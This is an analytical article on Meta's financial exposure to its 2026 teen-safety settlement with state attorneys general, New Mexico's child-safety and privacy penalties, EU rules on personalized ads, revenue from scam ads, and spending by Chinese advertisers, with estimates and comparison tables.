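On August 18, 2026, a federal trial began in Oakland, California, over claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey that Facebook and Instagram harm children. The states wanted up to $200 billion, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s $17.1B settlement stops short of sweeping social media restrictions*. Eight days later, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) reported in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

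Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the terms, which a judge has approved. Children under 13 may not have accounts on either app, and Meta must invest in better technology to find those who do. It must also get better at identifying teenagers who give an adult's date of birth.

Teenagers under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, which they can't lift without a parent's permission. By default, they also can't view their feeds, Stories or Reels between midnight and 6 a.m., and most notifications are silent from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. Direct messages are exempt from these limits. Teenagers or their parents can choose a feed that Meta's recommendation systems do not personalize and can turn off autoplay, but neither change is made by default. Most of the terms last ten years.

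Meta does not appear to have published an estimate of the lost revenue, but outside observers mostly expect it to be small. Constellation Research's *Meta Settles Lawsuit to the Tune of $17 Billion* argues that the time limit will affect the heaviest users, while other teenagers can keep scrolling during the after-school hours that are valuable to advertisers. A marketer quoted by the trade site Net Influencer said that teenagers make up less than 10% of Meta's American users.

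According to a summary by Game Industry Library, the analyst Eric Seufert doubts that the limits will noticeably reduce daily active people, because teenagers who use the apps less still count as active. He is probably right about the count, but Meta's revenue depends on how many ads people see, and a teenager who stops after two hours instead of four sees perhaps half as many.

Meta earned about $28.9 billion from users in the United States and Canada in the third quarter. If teenagers accounted for 10% of that, or $2.9 billion, and the limits cut the number of ads they see by 25%, Meta would lose roughly $720 million a quarter, or 1.1% of its worldwide ad revenue. The real loss is likely to be smaller, because teenagers have less money to spend than adults and Meta gives advertisers fewer ways to target them.

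The third-quarter results are too early to test this, since the judge approved the agreement only about five weeks before the quarter ended. A larger loss could come later if teenagers get used to another app and keep using it as adults. Meta has urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt similar limits, which would make switching less attractive.

Meta agreed to pay the states about $18 billion in annual installments over ten years, of which $12.7 billion is guaranteed. It owes the other $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube introduce restrictions of their own, including a one-hour daily limit, and pay the states matching amounts. Some reports put the total at $17.1 billion, probably because they leave out Texas, which made a separate agreement, as AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains.

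The guaranteed payments come to about $320 million a quarter, or 0.5% of third-quarter ad revenue. Ten annual payments of $1.27 billion are worth about $9.8 billion today at an interest rate of 5%, close to the $9.89 billion charge in Meta's accounts. The charge therefore seems to cover only the guaranteed payments.

Investors took the settlement calmly. The University of Georgia's *Will Meta’s mega-settlement change social media?* notes that some analysts even considered it good news because it reduced uncertainty. But the settlement does not end all the litigation over young people. New Mexico won separate judgments of more than $900 million in a child safety case, and Meta is challenging them, according to Fortune (2026).

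### The New Mexico privacy penalty

New Mexico's $25 billion penalty comes from a different case, over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which became public in 2018 and involved data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. The state argued that Facebook had misled people about its handling of user data, misinformation and hate speech. Smalley (2026) reported in *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* that in September 2026 a jury found 43 million violations of the state's unfair practices law.

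Each violation carried a penalty of up to $5,000, so the total could have been nearly $220 billion. On October 21, Judge Francis Mathew set the total penalty at $25 billion, or about $580 per violation. Meta said it would appeal and expected to win, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026).

Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) reported in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* that legal experts think Meta has a strong case for a reduction. The penalty amounts to nearly $12,000 for each of New Mexico's roughly 2.1 million residents. By comparison, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationwide, settled its own privacy case against Facebook after the same affair for $5 billion in 2019.

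A failed appeal could be expensive because the penalty carries interest of 15% a year until Meta pays it, or $3.75 billion a year on the full amount. A two-year delay would add $7.5 billion, although the interest would presumably fall too if a higher court reduced the penalty.

The table compares the payments in the American cases with Meta's third-quarter advertising revenue of $63.06 billion.

| Payment | Amount | Share of one quarter's ad revenue | Status |
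|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the states, guaranteed part | $12.7bn | 20% | Due over ten years |
| Settlement with the states, conditional part | $5.3bn | 8% | Depends on TikTok and YouTube |
| New Mexico, child safety | More than $0.9bn | More than 1% | Meta is challenging it |
| New Mexico, privacy | $25bn | 40% | Meta plans to appeal |

Meta could pay the whole privacy penalty from its $82.4 billion of cash and securities. The penalty equals about nine weeks of its capital spending in the third quarter. But Meta's free cash flow is already negative, so it would probably have to borrow more or build more slowly.

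The penalty is for past statements, and Meta would not lose any advertisers or ad slots by paying it. The scandal doesn't seem to have led many advertisers to leave. Meta's annual revenue has more than tripled since 2018, reaching $201 billion in 2025, according to PBS.

Other states seem unlikely to bring similar cases over Cambridge Analytica, because the events are about a decade old and many legal deadlines have probably passed. But the judgment could encourage states to count violations the same way in newer cases, where even a small penalty per violation can add up to a very large total. Such penalties might then become a recurring cost.

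### Less personalized ads in Europe

European rules are a more direct threat to ad revenue because they limit the data that Meta's models can use. The Digital Markets Act, a European Union law for the largest technology platforms, requires Meta to get users' consent before combining their personal data across its services for advertising. Meta must offer people who refuse an equivalent service that uses less of their data.

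In 2023, Meta began offering Europeans a choice between paying for an ad-free subscription and accepting fully personalized ads. The European Commission decided that this was not a free choice and fined Meta €200 million in April 2025. The fine was about $230 million, or 0.4% of Meta's ad revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

By then, Meta had added a third option, a free version with less personalized ads. These rely mainly on what someone views in the current session and on basic details such as age and location. The Commission still had to decide whether this was enough. In October 2025, Meta warned investors that further changes could have a "significant negative impact" on its European revenue before the end of the year.

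In January 2026, Meta told investors that it had agreed with the European Commission on further changes to its less personalized ads and would begin introducing them that quarter. Users now get a clearer choice between sharing all the data for fully personalized ads and sharing less. In its April outlook, Meta still warned of legal trouble in Europe, but its example was youth-related trials in the United States.

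The cost depends on how many people choose the less personalized ads and how much less those ads earn. Meta said the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and Switzerland supplied 16% of its revenue in 2024. If their share was the same in the third quarter of 2026, they brought in about $10.1 billion in advertising revenue that quarter.

Wernerfelt and colleagues found that gaining a customer cost advertisers 31% more when Meta could not target likely buyers. If advertisers refused to pay more per customer, they would pay about 24% less per impression (1 ÷ 1.31 ≈ 0.76), which is roughly how much less Meta would earn. The table below applies that reduction to Europe.

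| Share of European ad revenue affected | Lost revenue per quarter | Share of Meta's ad revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.24bn | 0.4% |
| 30% | $0.72bn | 1.1% |
| 100% | $2.39bn | 3.8% |

The actual reduction could be larger than 24%, because less personalized ads also exclude much of the data on what people do in Meta's apps. Even so, the loss would become a serious problem for the whole company only if most Europeans chose these ads.

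There is no obvious sign of such a loss so far. Ad impressions in Europe rose 13% in the second quarter of 2026, after the rollout had begun, and Meta's revenue outside the United States and Canada grew about 21% in the third quarter. Neither figure isolates the effect of the new choice, because impressions don't measure price and strong growth in Asia or Latin America could offset a weaker result in Europe.

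The Commission can also reopen the question if it decides the new version falls short. It can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day it fails to comply with a decision. At Meta's third-quarter revenue, the maximum would be about $35 million a day, or roughly $3.2 billion a quarter.

### Revenue from scam ads

Some of Meta's revenue comes from ads that break its own rules. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (2025) described internal documents from Meta's finance, engineering, safety and lobbying teams. In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including fake online shops, investment frauds, illegal casinos and prohibited medical products.

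A narrower estimate covered "higher risk" ads, which showed clear signs of fraud. Meta showed its users about 15 billion of them a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. Its systems flagged many of the advertisers as suspicious, but Meta banned an advertiser only if the systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Below that level, it charged suspected scammers more for their ads to discourage them, but kept the money from those who paid.

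Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and that many of the ads it covered turned out to be legitimate. He said Meta had made the estimate to plan its spending on enforcement, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 18 months. He did not give a corrected figure. His objection to the broad estimate is plausible, since a system that flags anything suspicious will catch some honest businesses, but it is less convincing for the $7 billion, which covered a narrower group of ads.

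The documents also contained targets for reducing the share. The table applies them to ad revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It is not publicly known whether Meta met the targets.

| | Share of revenue | Equivalent in Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for 2024 | 10.1% | $6.4bn |
| Target for the end of 2025 | 7.3% | $4.6bn |
| Target for the end of 2026 | 6.0% | $3.8bn |

Scam ads make Meta's revenue look healthier than it is, but they probably do not explain its recent growth. If scam ads' share of revenue stayed the same, revenue from legitimate ads grew 26%, the same rate as total revenue. If that share fell from 7.3% to 6% over the year, legitimate ad revenue grew about 28%. Scam ads would have contributed disproportionately to growth only if their share had risen.

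Meta would also lose less than these amounts if it removed every scam ad, because other advertisers would fill the slots. Suppose a scammer values 1,000 impressions at $15, and two honest shops value them at $12 and $11. The scammer wins and pays $12, the minimum needed to beat the first shop. Without the scammer, the first shop wins and pays $11, so Meta loses only $1. The loss is larger where few honest advertisers want the slot. Removing scammers would also lower prices in auctions they lose, because their bids push up what the winner pays.

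Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its total revenue by up to 4.8%, according to internal documents that Reuters reported on in December 2025. For the third quarter of 2026, 4.8% of ad revenue is $3.0 billion. The loss would include revenue from honest businesses that failed or refused to complete the checks.

Expected fines gave Meta little reason to accept such a loss. According to the first Reuters article, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion over scam ads, while the ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. After the article appeared, two US senators asked the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, and the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025. The $1 billion estimate may be too low given the large penalties that US states won in other cases in 2026.

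### Advertisers in China

China blocks Meta's apps, but Chinese companies advertise on them to reach customers abroad. These companies spent more than $18 billion with Meta in 2024, about 11% of its revenue, according to Reuters' *Meta tolerates rampant ad fraud from China to safeguard billions in revenue* (2025). If the share was the same in the third quarter of 2026, they accounted for about $6.9 billion of ad revenue.

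Meta calculated that about 19% of its 2024 revenue from China, more than $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. That amount overlaps with the $16 billion worldwide estimate, so adding the two would count some revenue twice. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Reuters reported that Meta then paused the team's work after Zuckerberg became involved, and that the share had risen back to about 16% by mid-2025. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to work harder against scams everywhere, including in China.

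The legitimate part of this revenue is also at risk because it depends on trade between China and the countries where the ads appear. In spring 2025, the United States ended a tax exemption for small parcels from China, which had helped retailers such as Temu and Shein sell cheaply to Americans. On Meta's April 2025 earnings call, Li said some Asian online exporters had already reduced their American advertising. They had moved part of that spending to other countries but were spending less overall.

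Meta's revenue still grew 22% in the second quarter of 2025, faster than in the first. Other advertisers seem to have bought many of the ad slots that the exporters gave up. Losing all Chinese advertisers would be much harder to absorb, especially in product categories where they compete mainly with one another and their bids set the price.

Meta's regional figures don't show this dependence because they count revenue by where the user is. When a shop in Shenzhen pays to reach someone in Ohio, the money appears under the United States and Canada, where Meta's revenue grew fastest in the third quarter of 2026. Some of what looks like strong American demand could therefore come from Chinese exporters, and a new tariff could weaken it even if American shoppers and businesses were doing well.
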